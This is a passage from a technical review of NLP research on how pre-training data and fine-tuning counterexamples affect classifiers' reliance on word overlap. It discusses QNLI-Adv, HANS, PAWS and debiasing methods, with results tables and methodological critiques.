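The bar only marks the end of the first block. If 814 is hidden, the model can infer it from 812, 813 and 815 together, but not from any one of them. If 815 is hidden, the answer could be 811 or 815. Chiang and Lee call this an implicit dependency. All the tokens that help are within three places of the hidden one.

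### From numbers to English words

A model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Before fine-tuning a model pre-trained only on numbers, Chiang and Lee use each number's vector as the starting vector for an English token. For example, "is" might start with the vector for 0. Fine-tuning then adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model.

They tried assigning the vectors at random and by frequency. In the frequency method, the tenth most common number became the tenth most common English token. The choice did not change their findings, but assignment by frequency would let the word-pair model keep some information about English, such as which words tend to follow "New". They don't specify which method produced the word-pair results.

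In another experiment, they kept the pre-trained layers but replaced all the token vectors with random ones. The model then did as badly as one without pre-training. Pre-training on an artificial corpus therefore helps only if the model keeps the vectors that its layers were trained with, even though those vectors now stand for unrelated words.

### Scores on ordinary QNLI

The table gives results for QNLI and two other GLUE tasks, STS-B and SST-2. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation between its ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. In SST-2, the film-review task, each example has only one text.

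| Pre-training corpus | QNLI (%) | STS-B | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 18.6 | 82.2 |
| English | 84.5 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Kannada | 76.8 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Uniform | 60.4 | 17.3 | 81.9 |
| Single words | 61.5 | 21.5 | 81.2 |
| Word pairs | 62.1 | 23.6 | 81.7 |
| Flat-2 | 75.8 | 38.5 | 79.5 |
| Flat-4 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Flat-128 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 81.1 |
| Nested parentheses | 79.4 | 62.0 | 81.1 |
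| Shuffle-4 | 71.1 | 27.1 | 81.8 |
| Shuffle-6 | 75.9 | 28.9 | 81.0 |
| Shuffle-64 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 80.5 |

Pre-training on data that matched the frequencies of English words or word pairs did not improve QNLI accuracy. Pre-training on corpora in which tokens depend on one another raised it by 9 to 17 points. The model pre-trained on nested parentheses, with no human language, did better than the one pre-trained on Kannada.

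None of these artificial corpora helped on SST-2. The gains may be in two-sentence tasks because comparing sentences requires relating tokens in different places, which the structured corpora give practice in, whereas judging a review in SST-2 depends more on knowing what words mean. Looking for copies can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Shuffle corpora also helped and contain few repeated numbers.

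Chiang and Lee conclude that longer dependencies in the pre-training data improve results. That holds for the average over the six tasks, but not for QNLI, where accuracy hardly changes between Flat-4 and Flat-128 or between Shuffle-6 and Shuffle-64. For the Shuffle corpora, the rise in the average beyond N = 6 comes entirely from STS-B. Without STS-B, the average gain falls slightly, from 5.6 points for Shuffle-6 to 5.0 for Shuffle-64.

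In an earlier experiment, Chiang and Lee (2020, *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*) used larger models, with 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, but only one random seed. QNLI accuracy was 60% without pre-training, 83% after pre-training on English, and 77% after pre-training on either Kannada or nested parentheses. Structure alone did not guarantee a gain this large, since protein sequences gave 65% and Java code 67%, about the same as the 66% from random tokens. In the later study, random tokens gave no improvement, so a difference of a few points between corpora may depend on the set-up.

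The size of the vocabulary also mattered. When the nested corpus used only 50 different numbers, QNLI accuracy was 62%, compared with 76% for 5,000 numbers. The vectors of tokens that never appear in pre-training get little useful training. When Chiang and Lee copied the 50 trained vectors over the unused ones before fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 73%. The same change did not fix the protein model, whose alphabet has at most 26 letters, so its small vocabulary was not the main problem.

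### Habits that carry over to English text

Chiang and Lee also looked at how the pre-trained models process English sentences from SQuAD. They wanted to know which position in a sentence depends most on the middle token. For each other position j, they hid token j and measured how uncertain the model's guess was. They then hid the middle token i as well and measured the uncertainty again:

j* = the position j with the largest value of H(P with i and j hidden) − H(P with only j hidden)

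P is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at position j, and H is the entropy of P, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is certain. If hiding the middle token makes the model much less certain about the token at j, the model was using the middle token to predict it.

The models retained patterns they had learned from the artificial corpora. For Shuffle-4, the most affected position was usually within three places of the middle. Flat-4 produced a narrower spread than Flat-6. For nested parentheses, the counts alternated between high and low as distance increased. The rule that generates the corpus would produce this alternation, because only complete pairs can come between a number and its copy, so the distance between them is always odd.

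Fine-tuning may change these tendencies, but the experiment does not test this. It does make it plausible that a model pre-trained on a nested corpus could learn to look for copies and continue to do so in a task such as QNLI.

### Pairing each question with itself

QNLI-Adv tests how a fine-tuned QNLI classifier behaves when word overlap is as high as possible. Chiang and Lee made it by pairing questions from QNLI's validation set with themselves, so a classifier might receive "How many people live in Nigeria?" twice. The correct label is always non-entailment.

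They explain that they wanted an extreme case. If a classifier has learned only that high overlap goes with entailment, it should label a pair with 100% overlap as entailment. Fine-tuning used the ordinary QNLI training data, without any such pairs.

The fourth column below is 100 minus the QNLI-Adv accuracy, since the only possible mistake is labelling a copy as entailment. The last column is the largest percentage of non-entailment pairs in ordinary QNLI that the model could have labelled as entailment, given its accuracy a. Half of the QNLI pairs are non-entailments, so this limit is 2 × (100 − a) per cent, reached if all the model's mistakes are on those pairs.

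| Pre-training corpus | QNLI (%) | QNLI-Adv (%) | Copies called entailment (%) | Ordinary non-entailments called entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 64.8 | 35.2 | at most 31.0 |
| Kannada | 76.8 | 8.6 | 91.4 | at most 46.4 |
| Nested parentheses | 79.4 | 1.0 | 99.0 | at most 41.2 |
| Shuffle-4 | 71.1 | 1.1 | 98.9 | at most 57.8 |
| Word pairs | 59.8 | 53.8 | 46.2 | at most 80.4 |
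| None | 62.1 | 0.1 | 99.9 | at most 75.8 |

The English and nested models are about 5 points apart on QNLI but 64 points apart on QNLI-Adv. In-distribution accuracy does not reveal this larger gap. The nested model has the second-best QNLI score in the table, yet it classifies nearly every copied question as an answer.

The last column helps to rule out the explanation that the models simply answer "entailment" too often, whatever the input. The nested model labels 99.0% of copies as entailment but at most 41.2% of ordinary non-entailments, so something about the copies makes that answer more likely. The same reasoning applies to Kannada, Shuffle-4 and the model without pre-training. It also applies, narrowly, to English, where the figures are 35.2% and at most 31.0%, so English pre-training did not remove the problem.

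Chiang and Lee conclude that models pre-trained without English are more likely to learn spurious cues. They suggest that a model is less robust if pre-training has not taught it what words mean in the task's language. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

### A question in the wrong place

Copying the question into the second position changes the type of sentence there as well as the word overlap. In ordinary QNLI, the second text is a sentence from Wikipedia and almost always a statement, while in QNLI-Adv it is always a question. A classifier could score 100% on QNLI-Adv without comparing the two texts, either by rejecting every pair whose second text is a question or by always answering "non-entailment".

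The English model may have benefited from this. It saw both questions and statements in pre-training, and may have learned that texts beginning with "how many" or "which" rarely supply the number or name being asked for. It could then reject a copied question because of its form and still rely on word overlap when the second text is a statement. The other models saw English questions only during fine-tuning, nearly always in first place, which gave them no basis for associating a question in second place with either label.

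Unfamiliar input can also lower a score, as Joshi and colleagues argue about HANS. A classifier without English pre-training may choose an arbitrary label when the second text is a question, and that label may happen to be entailment.

Identical texts are also a special case. When Zhang and colleagues built PAWS, crowdworkers sometimes corrected a scrambled sentence back into the original. The researchers removed the resulting identical pairs from the test data but kept them in the training data, where they make up about 8%. They explain that a model trained without these pairs would give identical sentences low similarity scores. How a classifier treats exact copies can therefore depend on details of its training data, and may reveal little about how it treats different sentences that share many words.

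Rajaee and colleagues' results on SNLI support the same conclusion, because BERT's accuracy on non-entailments collapsed only at complete overlap. A QNLI model could have a similar threshold. QNLI-Adv contains only pairs with complete overlap in the same word order, so it doesn't test whether a classifier also fails when a sentence repeats eight words out of ten.

Two more sets of pairs would separate the effect of word overlap from the effect of the second text being a question. The first would pair each question with a different question that shares few of its words. If a classifier rejects these pairs but accepts a question paired with its copy, the overlap is probably the reason. The second would pair each question with a statement that repeats its words without answering it, such as "What was the median income for a household in the city?" with "The census recorded the median income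 for a household in the city." If the English model did as well on these pairs as on QNLI-Adv, recognising questions could not explain its score.

### What the weakest models do

The word-pair model scored 53.8% on QNLI-Adv, well above the models pre-trained on Kannada or nested parentheses. Chiang and Lee call this score unreasonably high and attribute it to guessing. They argue that the model is not much better than chance on ordinary QNLI, so random guessing would score about 50% on QNLI-Adv.

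But the model without pre-training is about as weak on QNLI, at 62.1%, and scores 0.1% on QNLI-Adv. If poor accuracy led to guessing, this model should also have scored about 50% there. A classifier with low accuracy can still be highly consistent if it follows a rule that predicts the label only slightly better than chance.

The word-pair model also does somewhat better than guessing. If QNLI-Adv includes all 5,463 validation pairs, random guessing would score between 48.7% and 51.3% about 95% of the time. The model's scores of 59.8% and 53.8% are both above that range.

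A more likely explanation is that the word-pair model hardly compares the two texts. In its corpus, the tokens next to a hidden token contain nearly all the information about it, so pre-training does not teach the model to relate distant positions. The model could reach 59.8% on QNLI from the Wikipedia sentence alone, since a RoBERTa classifier given only the sentence reached 63.9% in Le Bras and colleagues' experiments. A model that used only the sentence would not respond to overlap, and its answers on QNLI-Adv would depend on how its cues for Wikipedia sentences happen to apply to questions.

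The same possibility makes the most striking number in the table, the 0.1% scored by the model without pre-training, weaker evidence of reliance on overlap. That model also scores below 63.9% on QNLI, so it may not be comparing the texts. If it had learned that short sentences tend to be answers, it would call most questions entailment because they are short, and its 0.1% would have nothing to do with shared words. The scores of the Kannada, nested and Shuffle-4 models are better evidence, because their QNLI accuracy of 71% to 79% is too high for a classifier that reads only the sentence, unless it finds cues that RoBERTa missed.

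The word-pair model's QNLI score also differs between two of the paper's tables. The main GLUE table gives it the same score as the model without pre-training, 62.1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three seeds. The table with the QNLI-Adv results gives 59.8%. All the other QNLI scores agree between the two tables. The 59.8% may be a misprint, or it may come from a different fine-tuning run that went badly. If it does come from a different run, the 53.8% might come from that run as well.

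### The flat result on PAWS

For a second test of word overlap, Chiang and Lee fine-tuned the models on QQP and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS, whose question pairs share nearly all their words.

| Pre-training corpus | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.6 | 43.0 |
| Kannada | 81.8 | 44.0 |
| Nested parentheses | 80.9 | 43.0 |
| Shuffle-4 | 79.1 | 42.8 |
| Word pairs | 77.2 | 42.7 |
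| None | 77.6 | 43.9 |

They conclude that all the models are equally vulnerable, and suggest that PAWS is so difficult that it does not separate good models from bad ones. The choice of score is part of the problem. F1 combines two rates, the share of predicted paraphrases that are right and the share of true paraphrases that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of paraphrases the classifier identifies, FP the number of other pairs it wrongly labels as paraphrases, and FN the number of paraphrases it misses. If a classifier labels every pair as a paraphrase, FN is zero, and F1 depends only on p, the share of true paraphrases in the test set: F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

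That share follows from another model's results. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested a large ELECTRA model on the same part of PAWS. It correctly classified 93.7% of the paraphrases, 42.0% of the other pairs and 56.6% of all pairs, which implies that about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases. With p = 0.28, a classifier that always answers "paraphrase" has an F1 of about 44, almost exactly what all six of Chiang and Lee's models scored.

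F1 also changes little when a classifier improves slightly. After one pass through the QQP training data, a RoBERTa-base model in Bandel and colleagues' study correctly labelled 93.7% of the paraphrases and 9.3% of the other pairs, again giving an F1 of about 44. The ELECTRA model's F1 would be about 55. So PAWS can separate stronger models from weaker ones, but Chiang and Lee's models all score near the floor. Accuracy for each label would show whether any of them had begun to reject pairs whose meanings differ.

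The English model has no advantage on PAWS, where recognising a question does not help because both texts in a Quora pair are questions. This is weak evidence that its success on QNLI-Adv came from recognising that the second text was a question. PAWS also requires close attention to word order, which may be too hard for models of this size.

### One pre-trained model per corpus

Chiang and Lee report the variation between fine-tuning runs for the ordinary GLUE scores but not for QNLI-Adv, where it is likely to be much larger, as it is on HANS. All the pairs in QNLI-Adv follow a single pattern, making it even more uniform than HANS, so a small change in a classifier could switch its answer on most of them. If the 53.8% for the word-pair model is an average over three runs, the individual scores could have been as far apart as 1%, 61% and 99%.

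Repeating the fine-tuning would not be enough to rule out chance, because each corpus has only one pre-trained model. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The 56-point gap between English and Kannada is much larger than the gap of nearly 20 points that Sellam and colleagues found on HANS between pre-training runs, and the Kannada, nested and Shuffle-4 models all score below 10%. The English result is the least certain, and every comparison with English depends on it. Another model pre-trained on the same text might score 40% or 90%.

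The results may also depend on model size. Chiang and Lee say that preliminary experiments with 12-layer models confirmed all their observations, but they give no QNLI-Adv figures for those models. The 2020 experiments confirm the pattern only on ordinary QNLI. Standard BERT and RoBERTa models, which were pre-trained on far more text, have no QNLI-Adv scores either. The English model scores 84.5% on QNLI, well below the roughly 92% to 94% that such models reach, so its 64.8% on QNLI-Adv is weak evidence of how they would perform on that test.

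Searches for QNLI-Adv by name turn up no later paper that reuses it or repeats the experiment. Repeating it would take little work or computing, because anyone with the QNLI validation set can copy the questions, and pre-training and fine-tuning one of these models took 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Missing English or artificial data?

The QNLI-Adv results don't support blaming artificial pre-training data, although the study's abstract presents them as a weakness of models pre-trained on such data. The model without pre-training labeled 99.9% of the copies as entailment, and the Kannada model, pre-trained on a human language, labeled 91.4% that way. Like the nested and Shuffle-4 models, neither had been trained on English before fine-tuning. The paper's conclusion more accurately refers to models pre-trained without English.

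Compared with no pre-training, pre-training on the nested corpus raised QNLI accuracy by 17 points but left QNLI-Adv accuracy close to zero. It evidently helped the model with ordinary pairs without teaching it to reject copies. It may also have made the model rely more on overlap, since the nested corpus trains a model to find matching tokens. QNLI-Adv can't show whether it did, because a model that already labels 99.9% of copies as entailment can hardly score lower. A test with less extreme overlap could check this.

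Bandel and colleagues built a test of this kind, called ALSQA, from SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers rewrote questions to share more words with the paragraph, without changing whether the paragraph contained an answer. The set has 365 questions, about half of them answerable, so a model can't reliably get the label by always giving the same answer or by using the form of the second text. ALSQA uses whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, but the same rewriting would work for QNLI pairs.

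The Kannada result is the best evidence that English in particular matters, because it shows that pre-training on a human language is not enough. But unlike the Kannada model, the English model starts fine-tuning with vectors that already reflect the meanings of English words, has learned English grammar, and has seen English questions. Any of these differences could have helped it reject the copies.

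To separate them, one could randomly reassign the English model's vectors to English tokens, as Chiang and Lee did with the artificial corpora. This would scramble the word meanings but keep what the layers had learned about the structure of English. If the model then classified nearly all copies as entailment, its earlier success must have depended on word meanings.

The opposite experiment is also possible. Chiang and Lee (2020) took models pre-trained on other data and trained only the token vectors and the output layer on English text before fine-tuning. This slightly improved most GLUE scores, with the largest gain for the Java model. They did not yet have QNLI-Adv. Applying it to a nested-parentheses model with retrained vectors would show whether knowledge of English words is enough to stop a classifier from accepting a question as its own answer.

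## What does the fine-tuning data contribute?

Chiang and Lee varied the pre-training text and kept the fine-tuning data the same. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) instead varied the fine-tuning data for existing pre-trained models. They conclude that pre-training reduces reliance on word overlap mainly because a pre-trained model can learn from the few counterexamples in its fine-tuning data. When they removed those counterexamples, most pre-trained models did no better on HANS than models without pre-training.

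If they are right, changing only the fine-tuning should make a classifier rely less on overlap. Several recent methods do raise HANS scores, though they usually lower ordinary accuracy somewhat.

### Scores with and without pre-training

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), kept the version with the best ordinary accuracy and averaged the results over five random seeds. One BERT model started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. The figures for ESIM, which also has no language-model pre-training, come from earlier studies.

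| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS, Quora part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The overlap rule scores 50% on HANS, and all the pre-trained models beat that score, while the two models without pre-training do not. On PAWS, however, pre-training makes almost no difference, and BERT-base does worse than the same model with random weights. About 28% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score 28% and always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 72%. Every model in the table scores much closer to 28% than to 72%.

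RoBERTa was pre-trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of the amount of text. RoBERTa's text includes news and web pages, and the version in this study keeps capital letters, while the BERT version does not. RoBERTa also dropped BERT's next-sentence task, used larger batches and hid different words on each pass through the text. Chance may also contribute, since Sellam and colleagues found that BERT models pre-trained on the same text differed by nearly 20 points on HANS non-entailments. That is nearly 10 points on HANS as a whole, compared with the 11.6-point gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. Model size matters too, as BERT-large beats BERT-base by about 9 points with the same pre-training text.

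### Removing the counterexamples

MNLI has very few non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Tu and colleagues counted 727, about 0.2% of the training data. McCoy and colleagues found 261, and Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found 241. The counts probably differ because the three teams split and matched words differently.

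To test whether such pairs matter, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of MNLI's non-entailment pairs before fine-tuning, starting with those with the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell for all the models. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models scored close to 50%. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower the scores. RoBERTa-large was slightly more robust than the other models.

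However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, more than 30 times the 727 with complete overlap. Most of the removed hypotheses must therefore have contained at least one word that wasn't in the premise. The experiment shows that high-overlap non-entailments matter as a group, but it doesn't show that a few hundred pairs like those in HANS account for the effect.

Removing these pairs also takes away evidence against the overlap rule and makes the rule more accurate, because all the remaining pairs above a certain overlap are entailments. A model could learn the rule from those entailments even if pre-training had prepared it to handle HANS sentences. Removing high-overlap pairs of both labels would separate these two effects. Fine-tuning would then provide no evidence about high overlap, and the HANS score would better measure what pre-training contributes by itself.

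Tu and colleagues did not run the experiment on QNLI. QNLI's designers chose to keep sentences that resemble the question without answering it, so it may well have a larger share of counterexamples than MNLI. But none of its Wikipedia sentences is a copy of the question. If pre-trained models learn mainly from counterexamples similar to the test items, QNLI's training data would help little on QNLI-Adv.

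### Why PAWS needs more counterexamples

QQP has counterexamples too. Tu and colleagues found 247 non-paraphrases in which both questions contain exactly the same words. They suspected that PAWS was harder to learn than HANS and would take more examples, so they fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 PAWS pairs and, separately, on the same number of HANS pairs.

All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but on PAWS their accuracy rose slowly and barely reached 90% with all the training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more deeply nested phrases. BERT and RoBERTa did worse on PAWS as either sentence length or nesting depth increased.

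HANS may be easy to learn partly because it has only 30 templates. A model that has seen examples of every template can score 100% without learning anything that applies to other sentences. PAWS, which uses real sentences, has no such small set of patterns. The learning curves suggest that PAWS needs more examples, but they probably make learning to handle high-overlap pairs like those in HANS look easier than it is.

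### Longer fine-tuning

BERT-base stopped improving on ordinary MNLI and QQP after about three epochs, but its scores on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues link the later gains to counterexamples in the training data, such as MNLI non-entailments with at least 80% word overlap. The training loss on these pairs, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct labels, took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on similar held-out pairs levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all held-out pairs. Training that stops when ordinary accuracy levels off could therefore end before the model has learned from the counterexamples.

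Later studies disagree on how much longer fine-tuning improves HANS accuracy. Rajaee and colleagues compared 3 epochs with 20 and found that BERT's accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, while RoBERTa's went from 73.3% to 73.0%. BERT's gain is about as large as the variation between seeds, and RoBERTa's change is much smaller. Their BERT model also did slightly better after 3 epochs than Tu and colleagues' did in a 20-epoch run. However, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), a study of meaning representations in entailment models, reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 epochs significantly improves HANS accuracy, but it gives no figures.

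Some of the disagreement may come from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Many training programs lower it gradually to zero. In that case, a model three epochs into a 20-epoch run is still changing quickly, and its score is not comparable to that of a model that has finished a three-epoch run.

### Adding examples and adding tasks

A simple remedy for a shortage of counterexamples is to write more. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and HANS scores rose. But when they left entailments with a passive premise out of the added pairs, BERT got none of those entailments right in the test. The added pairs still included many non-entailments with passive premises, so BERT may have learned a new spurious cue, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

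Tu and colleagues tried multi-task training, in which a model learns from several datasets at once, using the same pre-trained layers for all of them but a separate output layer for each. They added SNLI, QQP and PAWS when the target task was MNLI, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS when it was QQP. Each arrow in the table runs from the score after training on the target task alone to the score after multi-task training.

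| Model | HANS (%) | PAWS, Quora part (%) | PAWS, Wikipedia part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5 → 68.2 | 36.1 → 45.9 | 46.9 → 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 → 72.8 | 42.6 → 51.7 | 49.6 → 57.7 |

Ordinary accuracy fell by about one point on MNLI and rose slightly on QQP. The improvement on PAWS is large, although 51.7% is still well below the 72% that a model would score by always answering "not a paraphrase". On HANS, multi-task training helped BERT-base but not RoBERTa-base or RoBERTa-large.

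The added challenge sets, which might have taught the models not to rely on word overlap, helped no more than the ordinary datasets. For BERT-base on PAWS, leaving out HANS lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Tu and colleagues then removed 228 non-paraphrases with complete overlap from QQP, the target dataset. PAWS accuracy fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random QQP pairs. Accuracy was also 44.3% when they removed the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, which was only an added dataset here.

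Fewer than 0.1% of the QQP pairs thus account for most of the gain from multi-task training. This is better evidence for the importance of counterexamples than the MNLI experiment is, because the researchers removed very few pairs, all of which closely resembled the test pairs.

Comparing HANS scores across its three types of pair is another way to check whether improvements come from similar counterexamples in MNLI. If they do, they should appear mostly on the lexical-overlap pairs, because 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are of that type.

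| Type of HANS pair | BERT-base (%) | BERT-base, multi-task (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Constituent | 59.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 |
| Subsequence | 52.7 | 53.1 | 63.9 |

The gains from multi-task training fit this prediction, at 13.7 points on lexical overlap and less than 3 on each of the other types. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT is similar across the three types, at 12.7 points on lexical overlap, 10.9 on constituents and 11.2 on subsequences. Tu and colleagues say that this advantage is also mainly on lexical overlap, but their figures do not support this. RoBERTa may be better at applying what it learns from one type of counterexample to other types, or its pre-training may help in a way that does not depend on counterexamples.

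### How quickly the overlap cue appears

Rajaee and colleagues tested whether BERT favours entailment for high-overlap pairs before fine-tuning. They placed a masked word between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no". They then fine-tuned BERT in this format on small numbers of MNLI examples.

| Training examples | MNLI (%) | HANS, entailment (%) | HANS, non-entailment (%) |
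|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 |

They conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training. But BERT can hardly do the task before fine-tuning, since guessing would give about 33% on MNLI, so it may show no bias because it is not yet comparing the sentences usefully. A model is also unlikely to learn to match words from only 32 examples if it had no such ability to begin with. Pre-training probably makes overlap easy to detect, and fine-tuning then associates it with the entailment label. The word-matching attention heads that Pham and colleagues found in four RoBERTa classifiers fit this explanation.

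Balancing the examples across levels of overlap helped only partly. With 64 examples, accuracy on HANS non-entailments was 35.1% instead of 1.1%. With 512, it was 15.8% instead of 0.1%, but the standard deviation between seeds was 16.5 points.

### Does the second round of training need counterexamples?

Rajaee and colleagues also question how much counterexamples matter. They used a method that first trains a simple word-averaging model on MNLI and lists the pairs it never learns, or learns and then forgets. The method then takes a BERT or RoBERTa model already trained on all of MNLI and trains it for a few more epochs on these roughly 66,000 pairs. This raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 63.9% to 73.8% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 82.7%.

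The selected pairs include many counterexamples, which seemed to explain the method's success. To test this, Rajaee and colleagues removed the 782 selected non-entailments with complete overlap in one run and all 6,350 with at least 80% overlap in another.

| Pairs in the second round | BERT, HANS non-entailment (%) | RoBERTa, HANS non-entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 29.3 | 48.2 |
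| All selected pairs | 55.9 | 69.7 |
| Without the 782 | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| Without the 6,350 | 51.1 | 60.8 |

They conclude that the counterexamples are not the main reason the method works. BERT keeps about four fifths of its gain on non-entailments when either group of counterexamples is removed, but RoBERTa loses about two fifths of its gain when the larger group is removed.

These results are compatible with Tu and colleagues' experiment, which removed counterexamples from all of the fine-tuning data. Here, the models had already seen the counterexamples in the first round, and the second round may have strengthened what they learned from them. Repeating the method without high-overlap non-entailments in either round would test this directly.

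### Training data written by a language model

Researchers increasingly use language models to write training examples. If a model that relies on spurious cues writes the data, those cues might become stronger. Zhang and Pavlick tested this with Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy to write MNLI-style pairs for a given label and collected about 1.8 million pairs without checking their quality. They used another copy as the classifier, first fine-tuning it on between 0 and 391,722 real MNLI pairs and then on up to 73,080 further pairs of one of three kinds:

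- real MNLI pairs
- randomly chosen synthetic pairs
- synthetic pairs chosen so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did

Training on random synthetic pairs had the expected effect, higher MNLI accuracy and lower HANS accuracy, only when the classifier had started with 20,000 real pairs. The classifier trained on all the real data also did noticeably worse on HANS after synthetic training, but its score did not fall steadily as the amount of synthetic data increased. In most settings, further training on real pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on random synthetic pairs. As training on the deliberately biased data went on, accuracy on HANS's lexical-overlap non-entailments dropped towards zero.

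Zhang and Pavlick's counts of pairs with complete overlap suggest why the random synthetic data did little harm.

| Label | Real pairs with complete overlap (%) | Synthetic pairs with complete overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.639 | 3.854 |
| Neutral | 0.053 | 0.123 |
| Contradiction | 0.132 | 0.241 |

Complete overlap is about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the real data for every label, so entailments make up a similar share of complete-overlap pairs in both, about 90% in the real data and 92% in the synthetic. At these rates, a random synthetic set of 73,080 pairs, split equally among the labels, should contain about 90 counterexamples with complete overlap. The biased set has none, which fits Tu and colleagues' account. But it also has far more entailments with complete overlap, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the damage.

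### Rewriting premises to go against a cue

A language model can also write counterexamples on purpose. Román Jaimes did this for cues in SNLI hypotheses, first finding two-word phrases that predict a label. Each phrase w gets a score for label l:

score(w, l) = log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The phrase "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions, has a score of log(1,784) × log(3), or about 8.2. Taking the logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from reaching the top of the list.

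A language model then edited the premises of pairs that contained these phrases so that a different label became correct, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. Two language models, including the one that wrote the edits, checked each new pair, and only pairs that both accepted stayed in the data. The resulting fine-tuning set had 14,631 original pairs and 14,631 edited ones. To keep the classifier from forgetting the original task, Román Jaimes mixed these with 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn afresh in every epoch.

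| ELECTRA-Small | Ordinary SNLI accuracy (%) | Both versions of a pair correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further fine-tuning | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Original and edited pairs only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| With ordinary pairs mixed in | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary pairs reduced the drop from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the improvement. However, the same procedure produced the edited pairs for both training and testing, and it introduced a new cue. It turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no edited pair is neutral. A classifier that learned to recognise an edited premise could rule out the neutral label. This might explain part of the improvement, and a test on pairs that people had edited would show how much. The method also targets phrases in the hypothesis, and Román Jaimes did not test it on HANS, so its effect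 on the word-overlap cue is unknown.

### Product-of-experts training

Product-of-experts training pairs the main classifier with a weak model that relies on spurious cues. During training, the program multiplies their probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one:

p(label) = softmax(log p_weak + log p_main)

Suppose the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 because of high overlap, and the main classifier gives both labels 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is 0.9. If entailment is correct, the loss is already small, and the main classifier learns little from the pair. If non-entailment is correct, the main classifier must give it a probability of 0.9 to bring the combined probability up to 0.5. Counterexamples therefore have more influence on training. At test time, the main classifier is used without the weak model.

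Mathew uses this name for a simpler method that gives each SNLI pair a weight based on how confident a hypothesis-only model is:

weight = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

Here ε is a small constant, and confidence is the highest probability that the model gives to any label, correct or not. The method therefore gives less weight to pairs on which the weak model is confidently wrong, whereas true product-of-experts training gives them more. These pairs are the counterexamples that matter most in Tu and colleagues' account.

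Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, but the evidence of a benefit is weak. Mathew reports that the classifier's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect classifier would agree with that model exactly when the model was right, so the ideal agreement equals the model's accuracy. Mathew gives two conflicting figures for that accuracy, and if the higher one, 57.7%, is correct, agreement was already too low before the change. The reported weights also don't match the formula. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, they differ by a factor of 10, but the formula gives a factor of about 3.7. On 150 pairs with negation and at least 50% overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs, and Mathew reports no results on HANS.

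Other studies have tested true product-of-experts training on HANS. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, it raised BERT's overall accuracy only from 63.9% to 66.9%, because a large gain on non-entailments (from 29.3% to 62.2%) was mostly offset by a loss on entailments (from 98.5% to 71.6%). The classifier rejected more high-overlap pairs, including many that it should have accepted. MNLI accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 80.0%.

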